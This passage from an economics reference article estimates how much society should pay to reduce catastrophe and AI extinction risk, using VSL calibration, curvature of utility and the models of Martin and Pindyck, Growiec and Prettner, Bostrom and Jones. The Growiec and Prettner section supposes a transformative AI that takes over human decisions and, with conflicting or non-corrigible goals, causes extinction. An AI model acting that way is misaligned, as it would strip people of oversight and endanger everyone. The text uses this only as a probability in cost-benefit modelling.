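They applied the model to seven catastrophes, none of which involves AI. They describe the probabilities and costs they used as speculative and largely illustrative. Each cost is a permanent tax on consumption.

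| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | WTP, θ = 2 | Avert it? | WTP, θ = 4 | Avert it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
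| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |
| All seven together | | 33.9% | | 44.2% | |

The WTP exceeds the cost in every row, but averting all seven catastrophes is never best. With θ = 4, the separate WTPs add up to 91% of consumption, about twice what people would pay to avert the whole set. The climate catastrophe moves from "no" to "yes" as θ rises because it is unlikely but very damaging, and high curvature gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

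The exception is θ = 1, where losing a given percentage of consumption lowers utility by the same amount at every level of consumption. A tax for one project then does not make the next tax harder to bear, so society can judge each project separately and carry out all those whose benefit exceeds their cost. Even in this case, the WTPs add up to more than the joint WTP.

The linear method justified paying $340 trillion to remove ten separate 1% risks of extinction. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. With θ = 2, removing all ten is worth 46% of consumption a year over 20 years. Applying the exact formula to each risk separately gives 8.3%, and adding the ten results gives 83%, which is still too high.

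The same logic applies to reducing a single risk partially, which matters because no AI policy is likely to remove the danger entirely. Martin and Pindyck show that halving the probability of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. With payments made over ten years, halving a 1% extinction risk is worth 8.3% of consumption a year, and eliminating it is worth 15.3%.

### Catastrophes that kill

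Most of that model concerns lost consumption. To include a virus, the 2015 paper used a rough conversion that treats the death of a given percentage of the population as a drop in everyone's consumption of at least five times that percentage. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) replaced the conversion with a proper treatment of death.

They consider an event that kills a random share of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. They use the VSL to find the drop in consumption that would be as bad for a living person as death. They need this step because their utility function has no intercept, so they can't set the utility of death at zero, and setting a dead person's consumption at zero would make each death infinitely bad. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption, the middle of the range they cite, death is as bad as losing seven-eighths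 of one's consumption. By comparison, Jones's R of 180 is 4.5 times 40 years of consumption.

The same arithmetic as before then gives society's loss. If 5% of people die, roughly as in the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, the linear figure is 5% × 7 = 35% of consumption. The equivalent drop in everyone's consumption is 0.35/1.35, or 26%. Although this model has no ū, the VSL determines the loss from deaths, as it does in the models with ū.

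Martin and Pindyck then estimate the value of eliminating such pandemics. They assume that one arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With θ = 3, people would give up around 10% of consumption forever to avoid them. About 40% of this is due to background risk, here the threat of deep recessions. Removing the recessions is worth about 23% of consumption. The two figures sum to 33%, but a general result in the paper implies that the WTP to remove both is below 31%, whatever the exact size and frequency of the disasters.

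This model fits extinction less well than it fits a pandemic. Martin and Pindyck let the utility of the dead depend on their wealth because people leave money to their children and others, but extinction leaves no heirs. If people mind dying less because their families will inherit, then a VSL measured from ordinary risks understates the loss from extinction, even for people who give no weight to the unborn.

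Multiplying the VSL by the population overstates what society would pay to save everyone from certain death. At the VSL, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Society couldn't pay that, and people's preferences don't imply that it would want to. Under the baseline utility function, the average American would pay at most 82% of consumption for 40 years to escape certain death, or $1.8 million, which is less than a fifth of the VSL.

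The real drop may be even steeper. A study by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues, which Martin and Pindyck cite, used data on the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people. It estimated the VSL at $8.4 million and the WTP to avoid certain death at only $447,000. If that is right, the exact formula with θ = 2 still overestimates the WTP to avoid very large risks. The result is weak evidence about a 1% risk, for which people would pay a small part of their income each year.

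## Choosing the value of being alive

The exact estimate also depends on the intercept, ū, which affects WTP through the annual value of life. For any curvature other than 1, this is

v = ū × c^(θ−1) − 1/(θ−1)

With θ = 2 and c = 1, the formula reduces to the baseline's ū − 1.

The formula multiplies the intercept ū by a power of consumption, so a value of ū is meaningful only for a given unit of consumption. Keeping ū at 5.5 but measuring consumption in dollars would give v = 5.5 × 56,000 − 1, which values one year of life at about 308,000 years of consumption. Calibrating ū to the VSL prevents this mistake, because ū then changes with the unit.

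### How WTP responds to the VSL

The table, calculated for this reference, shows what people would pay to remove a 1% risk of extinction at three values of the VSL. It uses θ = 2 and 40 remaining years of life.

| VSL | R | v | ū | Share of consumption a year, over ten years | Share of consumption, paid in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 90 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 8.3% | 47% |
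| $10 million | 180 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 15.3% | 64% |
| $15 million | 270 | 6.75 | 7.75 | 21.3% | 73% |

Tripling the VSL multiplies the payment by 2.6 if people pay over ten years, but only by 1.5 if they pay in a single year. With θ = 2, a 1% rise in v raises the share s by (1 − s)%, which is 0.85% when s is 15.3% and 0.36% when s is 64%. WTP is therefore almost proportional to v when payments are small and barely changes with v when they are very large.

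Jones uses the same range, with $5 million for people who think existing estimates overstate the value of life and $15 million to allow for some of the benefits of AI, such as longer lives. His optimal budgets for the three values are 8.3%, 15.8% and 20.2% of GDP a year. These resemble the figures in the ten-year column only by coincidence, because his also depend on how effective the spending is.

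The intercept can also come from a moral judgement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) follows the moral assumptions of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and values a year of healthy life at two natural log points of income. One log point is a rise in income by a factor of about 2.7. Utility in this model grows with the logarithm of income, death has a utility of zero, and everyone alive today has a v of 2, whether rich or poor. For an average American with 40 years left, this implies a VSL of about $4.5 million, and removing a 1% risk is worth 7.7% of consumption a year for ten years (calculated for this reference). That is close to the top row of the table, even though this method uses no wage data.

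### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Some published estimates are far higher. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an article in *Economic Modelling*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that society should be willing to give up most of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid extinction from AI. Growiec lists the article on *AI Doom*, a page on his university website, alongside his essays and short stories warning about AI.

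Their model starts with transformative AI (TAI), which eventually outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. Four probabilities describe what could happen:

- TAI arrives within the period considered, with probability p1.
- If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions from humans, with probability p2.
- If it takes over, its goals conflict with human wellbeing, with probability p3. The calculations assume that humanity then dies out immediately.
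- If its goals are good at first, TAI may still fail to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p4. Growiec and Prettner call such a system non-corrigible, and it causes extinction later.

The total probability of extinction is

p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

If each of the four probabilities is one half, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, consumption per person grows by 1.75% a year as long as humans make the important decisions, because humans slow production down. After a takeover, it grows by 30% a year in the main case, with a range from 5% to 40%. They call a takeover by a TAI with good and correctable goals "cornucopia". They discount future utility by 3% a year in the main case.

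Their flow utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

which becomes the logarithm of C when θ = 1. Death has a utility of zero, as in Jones's model.

They then consider a benevolent planner, an imaginary government that cares only about people's welfare. They ask how much extinction risk the planner should accept in exchange for faster growth and, if nobody can stop TAI, what share of consumption the planner would give up each year to guarantee cornucopia.

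### Their results

The April 2026 version takes θ = 1.5 as realistic. At that value, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for growth of 30% a year. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept TAI only if humanity had at least 196 years left after the takeover. If the risk kept growing along with consumption, the planner would never accept TAI.

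*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of slides from two months earlier, in February, used θ = 2 and reported a maximum tolerable risk of one in a hundred thousand. Lowering θ from 2 to 1.5 raised that maximum by a factor of more than 200.

On the second question, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up almost all consumption if θ is above 1. They therefore report detailed payments only for θ = 1, which they regard as a lower bound because most empirical estimates of θ are higher. The payments below assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

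| What the payment removes | Share of consumption, every year for ever |
| --- | --- |
| 1% risk of extinction at takeover, and a 1% risk 50 years later | 25% |
| 10% risk of extinction at takeover | 87.5% |
| 10% risk of extinction at takeover, and a 10% risk 50 years later | 93.9% |
| Certain extinction 100 years after takeover | 92% |
| Risk that grows with consumption | over 99.9% |

The payment in the first row is at least 10% at all the growth and discount rates they use. For the United States, they convert the 92% into 64% of GDP, or $17.3 trillion a year.

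These shares are drastic, but less so than they sound, because they apply to an economy that grows by 30% a year. A person who gave up 87.5% of consumption would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. But the first few years would be terrible, and the estimate assumes that people would agree to them.

Growiec and Prettner also overstate what the first row shows. They link it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts p(doom) below 0.01%, and conclude that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even on such a low estimate. But in the scenario they constructed for LeCun, TAI has a 50% chance of arriving and then only a 1% chance of taking over. The payments apply only after a takeover has happened, when the chance of extinction is about 2%, or 200 times the 0.01% that LeCun accepts today. If society had to start paying before it knew whether a takeover would happen,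 the planner in the same model would pay only about 0.14% of consumption a year (calculated for this reference).

### The value of life in their utility function

Growiec and Prettner do not use a VSL to set the intercept. Their utility function is the standard one with ū = 1/(θ−1), which makes utility zero when C = 1. The annual value of life then depends entirely on θ and on C0, the level of consumption at the start:

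v = (C0^(θ−1) − 1)/(θ−1)

With θ = 1, v is the natural logarithm of C0.

Their results reveal the value of C0. With logarithmic utility, growth rate g and discount rate ρ, total welfare is ln(C0)/ρ + g/ρ². The planner is indifferent when welfare without a takeover equals welfare with one, multiplied by the chance of survival. Solving for the tolerable risk gives

p = (0.30 − 0.0175)/(0.03 × ln(C0) + 0.30)

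They report p = 0.4536 for this case, so ln(C0) is 10.76 and C0 is about 47,000. Their results for θ = 1.5 and θ = 2 imply the same C0.

That looks like a year's consumption in dollars for someone in a rich country. Whatever the unit, it means people today consume 47,000 times the level at which life would be just as good as death. For an average American, who consumes $56,000 a year, that level would be $1.19 a year.

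The next table, calculated for this reference, shows what this implies. It assumes no growth, to isolate the effect of the intercept. The discount rate then cancels out, because people pay in the same years in which they benefit from being alive. With θ = 2, the formula for a permanent payment is s/(1−s) = δv.

| Utility function | v | Implied VSL | Payment for ever to remove a 1% risk of extinction |
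| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, θ = 2 | 4.5 | $10 million | 4.3% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1 | 11 | $24 million | 10% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 1.5 | 430 | $970 million | 90% |
| Growiec and Prettner, θ = 2 | 47,000 | $105 billion | 99.8% |

The first and last rows differ only in the intercept. In the last row, δv is 470, so people would give up 470/471 of their consumption and live on about $119 a year. With that intercept, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth 4.5% of consumption forever, slightly more than removing a 1% risk is worth in the baseline.

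We can check these values against everyday behaviour. An American's risk of dying in a car accident is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. A person with the baseline preferences would pay about $1,000 to avoid that risk. By the same exact formula, someone with Growiec and Prettner's utility function and θ = 2 would pay 99.5% of a year's consumption and live on less than $300 for the year. With θ = 1.5, they would pay 71%. People with either of these values of θ would not drive to work. With θ = 1, the payment is about $2,400, which is high but not absurd.

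The planner tolerates so little risk because of the same intercept. With θ = 2, utility can never exceed 1, and people who start at C0 = 47,000 already have 0.99998. Even unlimited growth would add only about 0.002% to their wellbeing, while extinction would take away all of it, so no gamble with a noticeable risk of extinction could be worth taking. In the baseline, unlimited growth could add 22%.

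This reference recalculated the tolerable risks with v set to 4.5 at every θ, keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates.

| θ | Tolerable risk, their intercept | Tolerable risk, v = 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but it lowers the tolerable risk from 65% to 10%, rather than from 45% to 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Most of that sensitivity comes from the value of life, which their normalization raises from 11 to 47,000 as θ goes from 1 to 2. Fixing v makes an even bigger difference to WTP. With v at 4.5, the permanent payment to remove a 1% risk is 4.4% of consumption at θ = 1 and 4.3% at θ = 2.

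The estimates with θ = 1 are less sensitive to the choice of intercept. The planner would pay 87.5% to remove a 10% risk, partly because life today has a high value and partly because extinction would prevent growth. The payment is 1 − e^(−0.1 × (v + 0.30/0.03)), where v contributes 10.76 to the sum in brackets and growth contributes 10. Lowering v to 4.5 reduces the payment to 77%, and removing the growth as well reduces it to 36%. The choice of intercept therefore matters less here than the assumption that consumption grows by 30% a year for ever.

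### The case for their normalization

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at C = 1 because, they argue, utility must not be negative in a model where death counts as zero. They interpret C as a multiple of the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, so a person dies if C falls below 1. They add that this interpretation makes the utility function independent of the units of measurement.

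Using a subsistence level is reasonable, and it solves the problem of units if C = 1 really is a subsistence level. But nobody can survive on $1.19 a year. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, C0 would be 56 for an average American, and v would be 4 with θ = 1, 13 with θ = 1.5 and 55 with θ = 2 (again calculated for this reference). The logarithmic version (θ = 1) would then be close to the VSL-based value of 4.5, but the version with θ = 2 would still imply a VSL of about $120 million.

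The baseline, by contrast, has a break-even level of about $10,000 a year, which is too high. So with θ = 2, the VSL and the break-even level cannot both be believable. A lower θ eases this conflict by reducing the break-even level. At a VSL of $10 million, it is about $5,300 with θ = 1.5 and about $620 with θ = 1.

Whether to match the VSL or a subsistence level depends on the size of the payment. Giving up 5% or 10% of consumption leaves an average American near their present standard of living, so what matters is how they trade money against safety around that level. The VSL measures this directly, if imperfectly, whereas a subsistence level is informative only if the utility function has the right shape down to poverty. The VSL is a weaker guide to payments that take most of a person's income.

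### Whether extinction needs a different value

The VSL is estimated from risks that leave most other people alive, and a higher value may be appropriate for extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that having children can partly or even fully hedge people against their own death, depending on how much they care about later generations, but it can't hedge them against extinction.

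This could justify raising v above 4.5. The logarithmic version's v of 11 means treating extinction as about 2.4 times as bad as one's own death. A parent who cares about two children as much as about themselves would consider it even worse than that. But a v of 47,000 requires regarding extinction as more than 10,000 times as bad as one's own death. Some people may hold that view for the sake of future generations, but then they should count those generations explicitly rather than through the choice of C = 1.

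*The Paradox of Doom* also finds an effect in the opposite direction. A higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may never come, and this weakens their incentive to pay to reduce the risk. This may help explain why societies spend little on such risks, but people's impatience is poor evidence of how much they would lose if everyone died.

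In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, θ determines both how willing people are to save for a richer future and how strongly they dislike gambles. They acknowledge that this prevents them from studying the two separately, and mention Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general kind of utility function, as a remedy. Their intercept also depends on θ, so the value of life does too. Setting ū from the VSL removes the link between θ and the value of life without requiring a more complicated model.

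Growiec and Prettner also doubt that a θ estimated from individual choices applies to humanity as a whole. Evolutionary theory suggests that people should be more averse to a risk that hits everyone at once than to an equal risk that hits individuals separately. If so, ordinary estimates of θ are too low for extinction. On the other hand, a few leaders of AI companies may decide whether to take the gamble. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these leaders are less risk-averse than most people, given their past success in business, and that competition may push them to take the gamble anyway. They offer this as a reason to consider θ = 1. But company leaders' attitudes are a poor guide to what everyone else would pay to stay alive, even though they help predict what will happen.

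## Counting the future that would be lost

The VSL comes from people who expect ordinary incomes and lifespans. If AI goes well, they may become much richer and live much longer, and billions of people may be born who would never exist if AI killed everyone. A payment based on today's VSL leaves all of this out.

The exact formula can include it. With θ = 2 and payments over T years, the largest acceptable share of consumption is still given by

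s/(1−s) = δR/T

but R, which was 180, becomes the value of everything a person would lose through extinction, measured in years of current consumption. The examples below start from the baseline share for removing a 1% risk with payments over ten years, which is 15.3%. Where no source is named, the calculations were made for this reference.

### Higher consumption

Suppose AI gives everyone unlimited consumption for the rest of their lives. In the baseline, this raises the utility of a year by 22%, from 4.5 to its ceiling of 5.5. Forty years are then worth 220 instead of 180, and the share rises from 15.3% to 18%. This is a high estimate, because it assumes that people live at the ceiling for all 40 years but still pay out of today's income.

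The ceiling is lower when utility is more curved (higher θ). Unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life by a fraction 1/((θ−1)v). If v is 4.5 today, that is 11% for θ = 3 and 44% for θ = 1.5. With log utility (θ = 1) there is no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are.

If consumption grows by 10% a year for 40 years, it ends up 55 times as high. With log utility, a year of life is worth 4.5 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The total over 40 years is 260, or 44% more than without growth, and the share of income society should pay rises from 16.5% to 22.9%. With θ = 2, the same growth adds only 17% to lifetime utility.

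The ceiling matters more for the question in *The A.I. Dilemma* of how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept to have AI at all. With θ = 2, Jones finds that they should accept up to 4.9% if AI raises growth to 10% a year, and only 7.1% if it makes consumption infinite at once. With log utility, they should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones considers that unappealing, and notes that much of the economics literature uses a θ above 1. But estimates of θ come from choices between fairly ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence about the value of consuming 55 times as much. WTP for a 1% risk doesn't depend much on that value.

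### Longer lives

If AI doubles the remaining years of life from 40 to 80, extinction takes away twice as much. R becomes 360, and the share rises to about 26.5%, a much larger increase than unlimited consumption produces.

Hall and Jones gave the reason in an earlier paper, *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*. In their basic model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of one year. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but an extra year of life adds a full year's utility.

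Hall and Jones use this to explain why health care's share of US spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and they project that the best share will probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. The trend fits the idea that consumption loses value faster than years of life do. But log utility with an intercept also predicts a rising share, so the trend isn't evidence for a ceiling. New medical technology also contributed to the rise.

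In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones says longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how many years people live. He considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29% if θ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if θ = 3.

Most of that jump comes from longer lives rather than consumption. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year in addition to mortality, so halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future worth about a third more. A 75% chance of that future is worth as much as the original for certain, so people would accept a risk of about 25% for the longer lives alone.

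Longer lives therefore make people more willing to take a risk to get AI, but also more willing to pay to reduce the risk if AI is coming anyway. These are consistent because the alternatives differ. In the first case, the alternative is to do without AI and die at the usual age. In the second, people expect the longer life whether or not they pay, and extinction could deprive them of it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching the superintelligence would then increase life expectancy even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone. On the same assumption, the formula above gives a WTP of 86% of consumption for ten years to remove a 1% risk.

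That figure is based on valuing year 1,390 of a life as much as year 30, and many people would disagree with that. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore also tries a utility function in which additional years are worth less, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. If that curvature is applied to the number of years left, a doubled lifespan is worth 1.67 times as much instead of twice as much. The share is then 23% for a doubled lifespan and 71% for 1,400 years. Nobody has made real choices about lives this long, so applying the curvature to them is a guess.

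AI could also make each year better in ways that consumption doesn't capture. Hall and Jones's full model has a separate term for health, which the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit. If better health made every year twice as good, the effect on WTP would be the same as doubling the number of years.

### Paying out of a higher income

Growth also makes the payments easier to bear. Suppose average consumption doubles to $112,000 before people start paying. A year of life then has a utility of 5, so 40 years are worth 200. Giving up a share s of consumption now costs only half as much utility as before, or s/(2(1−s)) a year. Setting the cost of ten years of payments equal to the loss from a 1% risk gives

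10 × s/(2(1−s)) = 0.01 × 200

so s/(1−s) is 0.4 and the share is 28.6%. In dollars, people would pay $32,000 a year, almost four times the $8,500 they would pay at today's consumption.

Most of the increase comes from the lower cost of paying. The share would be 26.5% if only that cost changed, compared with 16.7% if only the value of life changed.

This effect depends heavily on θ. In Hall and Jones's model, when θ is above 1, the dollar value of a year of life eventually grows θ times as fast as consumption. In the baseline, doubling consumption raises the VSL from $10 million to about $45 million. The US health department assumes that the VSL rises only in proportion to income. Under that assumption, R stays at 180 and the share stays at 15.3%. With log utility, the share rises only from 16.5% to 18.8%. The 28.6% share therefore results from choosing θ = 2, and the way agencies adjust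 the VSL does not support it.

Consumption doubles in about seven years at 10% growth but takes 35 years at 2%. At ordinary growth rates, the higher income would therefore come too late for a danger expected within a decade or two.

### Discounting and other causes of death

Discounting greatly reduces the value of years added to the end of life. It does not reduce the baseline WTP for removing an immediate risk, because the VSL is fixed at $10 million and discounting only shifts value from distant years to near ones. The table applies three discount rates to Bostrom's two life expectancies. It assumes the same risk of death every year and a VSL of $10 million for a person with 40 years left. Later payments are also discounted, so the shares for 40 years rise slightly as the discount rate rises.

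| Discount rate | 40 years count as | 1,400 years count as | Share for a 1% risk, 40 years left | Share for a 1% risk, 1,400 years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 15% | 86% |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 16% | 38% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 17% | 27% |

At a 3% discount rate, living 35 times as long is worth less than twice as much. Large estimates based on extreme longevity therefore apply mostly to people who hardly discount the future.

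WTP also falls when the danger is further away. In his 2025 study, Jones assumes that extinction would happen at the end of a ten-year period. A 40-year-old would then have only 30 years left to lose, and Jones discounts those by 1% a year. The loss falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, and the share worth paying to avoid a 1% risk falls from 15.3% to about 11%.

In Growiec and Prettner's results, discounting matters much more when the danger is distant. With log utility and 30% growth, their planner would pay 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk at takeover if the discount rate is 3%, and 81% if it is 5%. To avoid extinction that is certain to come a century after takeover, the planner would pay 92% at a 3% discount rate but 27% at 5%.

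Other causes of death work much like discounting, because preventing extinction by AI is worth less to someone who would soon have died of something else. Jones mentions nuclear war and asteroids, and his slides include them in the discount factor. Growiec and Prettner do the same by adding the annual risk of extinction from other causes to the discount rate. If that risk is 0.1% a year, people with 40 years left lose only about 2% of their expected remaining years. But it shortens humanity's expected future to 1,000 years, which matters a great deal to anyone who counts future generations.

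### People not yet born

Jones includes future people by adding their welfare to the value of the lives that present people would lose. In the formula used here, this gives

s/(1−s) = δ(R + F)/T

where F is the value that the people paying place on future lives, in years of current consumption per person alive today. Jones values a future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. Each future person therefore adds 360 if they count fully.

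| Future people counted for each person alive today | R + F | Share of consumption for a 1% risk, over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 180 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 216 | 18% |
| 1 | 540 | 35% |
| 10 | 3,780 | 79% |
| 125 (a trillion people) | 45,180 | 98% |

Ten future people given a tenth of full weight each count the same as one given full weight, so the third row may describe someone who cares a little about many generations. With one future person for each present person, Jones's optimal budget rises to 29.5% of GDP. The last two rows make more sense as moral claims about what society ought to give up than as predictions of what people would agree to pay.

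In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner derive the weight on later generations from how much people care about their descendants. A selfish person discounts the future by their own risk of death plus the risk of extinction. Someone who cares about descendants as much as themselves discounts only by the risk of extinction, provided the population is constant, because births replace the family members who die. If a person's own risk of death is 2.5% a year and the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, the future counts as about 38 years for the selfish person and 1,000 years for the person who cares equally about descendants. If the selfish person's loss is 180, as in the baseline, this difference raises WTP to remove a 1% risk from AI from 15% to 82%.

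Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene" view, in which a child is worth about half as much as oneself because it carries half of one's genes. Setting their parameter for this loss to one half makes the future count as 74 years and gives a WTP of 26%. People seem much less patient than any of these cases imply. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though with enormous uncertainty. Economists usually assume about 5% for the whole economy. Such behaviour gives little support for the 82%, unless one thinks people ought to care more about their descendants than they do.

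### Whether future people should count

Bostrom calls the view that considers only existing people "person-affecting", and contrasts it with an impersonal view that includes everyone who might ever live. Growiec and Prettner suggest that future people might be left out because a future may have value only if it comes about. On this view, people who are never born lose nothing. A more practical argument is that present people have to pay, and, as Shulman and Thornley warned, voters would reject the sacrifices required if future generations were counted in full. Leaving future people out also avoids having to guess whether there will be ten billion of them or a trillion.

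On the other side, extinction seems worse than the sum of the deaths it causes, since it would also end human history and everything people might still achieve. Counting only people alive today is also awkward when the danger is some years away, because if AI might kill everyone in ten years, the victims would include children not yet born. Counting everyone who would be alive then, with an average of 40 years left, raises the share from about 11% to about 14%. That seems a reasonable minimum and doesn't require any view about the distant future.

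Those who count later generations must also decide whether a larger population is better. Growiec and Prettner compare total welfare, which grows with the number of people, to average welfare, which does not. Counting total welfare is equivalent to lowering the discount rate by the rate of population growth, so the choice doesn't affect how they discount the future if the population is constant.

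Counting total welfare can also make the risk of extinction easier to justify. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), which extends Jones's work, shows that each percentage point of population growth caused by AI offsets a percentage point of annual extinction risk. An AI with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone would then be acceptable if it also made the population grow by 1% a year. People alive today would still face the risk of dying, and additional births would not compensate them for it.

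Jones finds something similar when he gives the future more weight. With θ = 2 and an AI that makes consumption infinite, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% depends on very low discounting and an unchanged birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

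The two views differ most clearly about delay. Waiting for safer AI is bad for people alive today, because many will die before it can extend their lives. Bostrom therefore concludes that even high risks are often worth accepting and that pauses should usually be short. In 2003 he had argued from the impersonal perspective, which his later paper sets aside, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

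Counting future people changes willingness to pay most when the risk is small. Removing a 1-in-10,000 risk is worth about 0.2% of consumption a year for ten years if only present people count, and 31% if a trillion future people count equally.

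## From willingness to pay to a budget: Jones's model

Every estimate so far assumes that paying eliminates the risk, but real spending may achieve much less. A large WTP justifies a large budget only if the money reduces the risk enough, so Jones's 2025 study adds an assumption about how much spending reduces it.

### The choice between consumption and safety

The model contains one decision. A person with income y spends x on reducing the risk, which Jones calls mitigation, and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The spending continues for a period of T years. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which is lower the more people have spent. If that doesn't happen, the person lives out the rest of their life, which has a total utility of V. Because V lies in the future, it is multiplied by a discount factor, β. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

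u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Another dollar for safety lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best budget the two changes are equal, which economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, δ′(x) is the change in risk from one more dollar of spending. It is negative, so the minus sign makes the right side positive.

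To express the budget as a share of income, s, multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c, which is the same as s/(1−s). The right side splits into three factors:

s/(1−s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk, δ(x), is the danger that remains at a given level of spending. The value of life, βV/(u′(c)c), is remaining life measured in years of current consumption. The risk and the value of life also appeared in the formula for WTP, but the elasticity is new. If the elasticity is zero, the budget is zero.

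Jones describes the decision as selfish, but it is better to think of x as a tax that selfish people would vote for, knowing that everyone else has to pay it too, than as an amount they would contribute voluntarily. In the model, N people each spend x, and the risk depends on the total, Nx. One American who stopped paying would therefore save the money and leave the risk almost unchanged.

### A first estimate of 1.8%

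Jones multiplies three rough numbers before specifying how spending affects the risk. He finds it plausible that spending 1% more would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01% of its current level, an elasticity of 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1% and the value of life to be 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society could do well to spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

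Jones has stated this conclusion with varying confidence. The January 2025 version called spending at least 1.8% "likely optimal", but the March version said only that it "could be optimal". In his July slides, Jones reached 1.8% again using an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. One of these inputs was ten times higher than before and the other ten times lower, so the matching result does little to confirm either calculation.

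The elasticity also depends on how much society already spends. If the budget is close to zero, raising it by 1% adds almost no money and can hardly affect the risk. The elasticity of 0.01 has to hold at the best budget, where nobody has observed it. To find that budget, Jones needs to assume how the risk varies across all levels of spending.

### How spending lowers the risk

The function he chooses is

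δ(x) = (1−φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove at most a share φ of this risk, so (1−φ)δ0 remains however much society spends. The parameter α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as total spending rises.

Nobody has much intuition about α, so Jones sets it by asking what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem. If the danger arrives in T years, spending a share s of GDP each year adds up to sT years of GDP and leaves a fraction (1−ξ)^(sT) of the removable risk.

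In the baseline, φ and ξ are both one half. Spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, leaving at least 0.5%, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. The first year's worth lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones notes in his August 2025 slides. A second lowers it to 0.625% and a third to about 0.56%.

The other inputs are more familiar. This table lists them with the ranges that Jones uses in his simulations.

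| Input | Symbol | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk if nothing is spent | δ0 | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Years until the danger arrives | T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of a statistical life | VSL | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
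| Curvature | θ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor for one year | – | 0.99 | fixed |

The VSL of $10 million corresponds to 180 years of consumption, which Jones reduces to about 120 because the danger is ten years away.

### The published results

At these values the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Case | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains | Removable risk eliminated |
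| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
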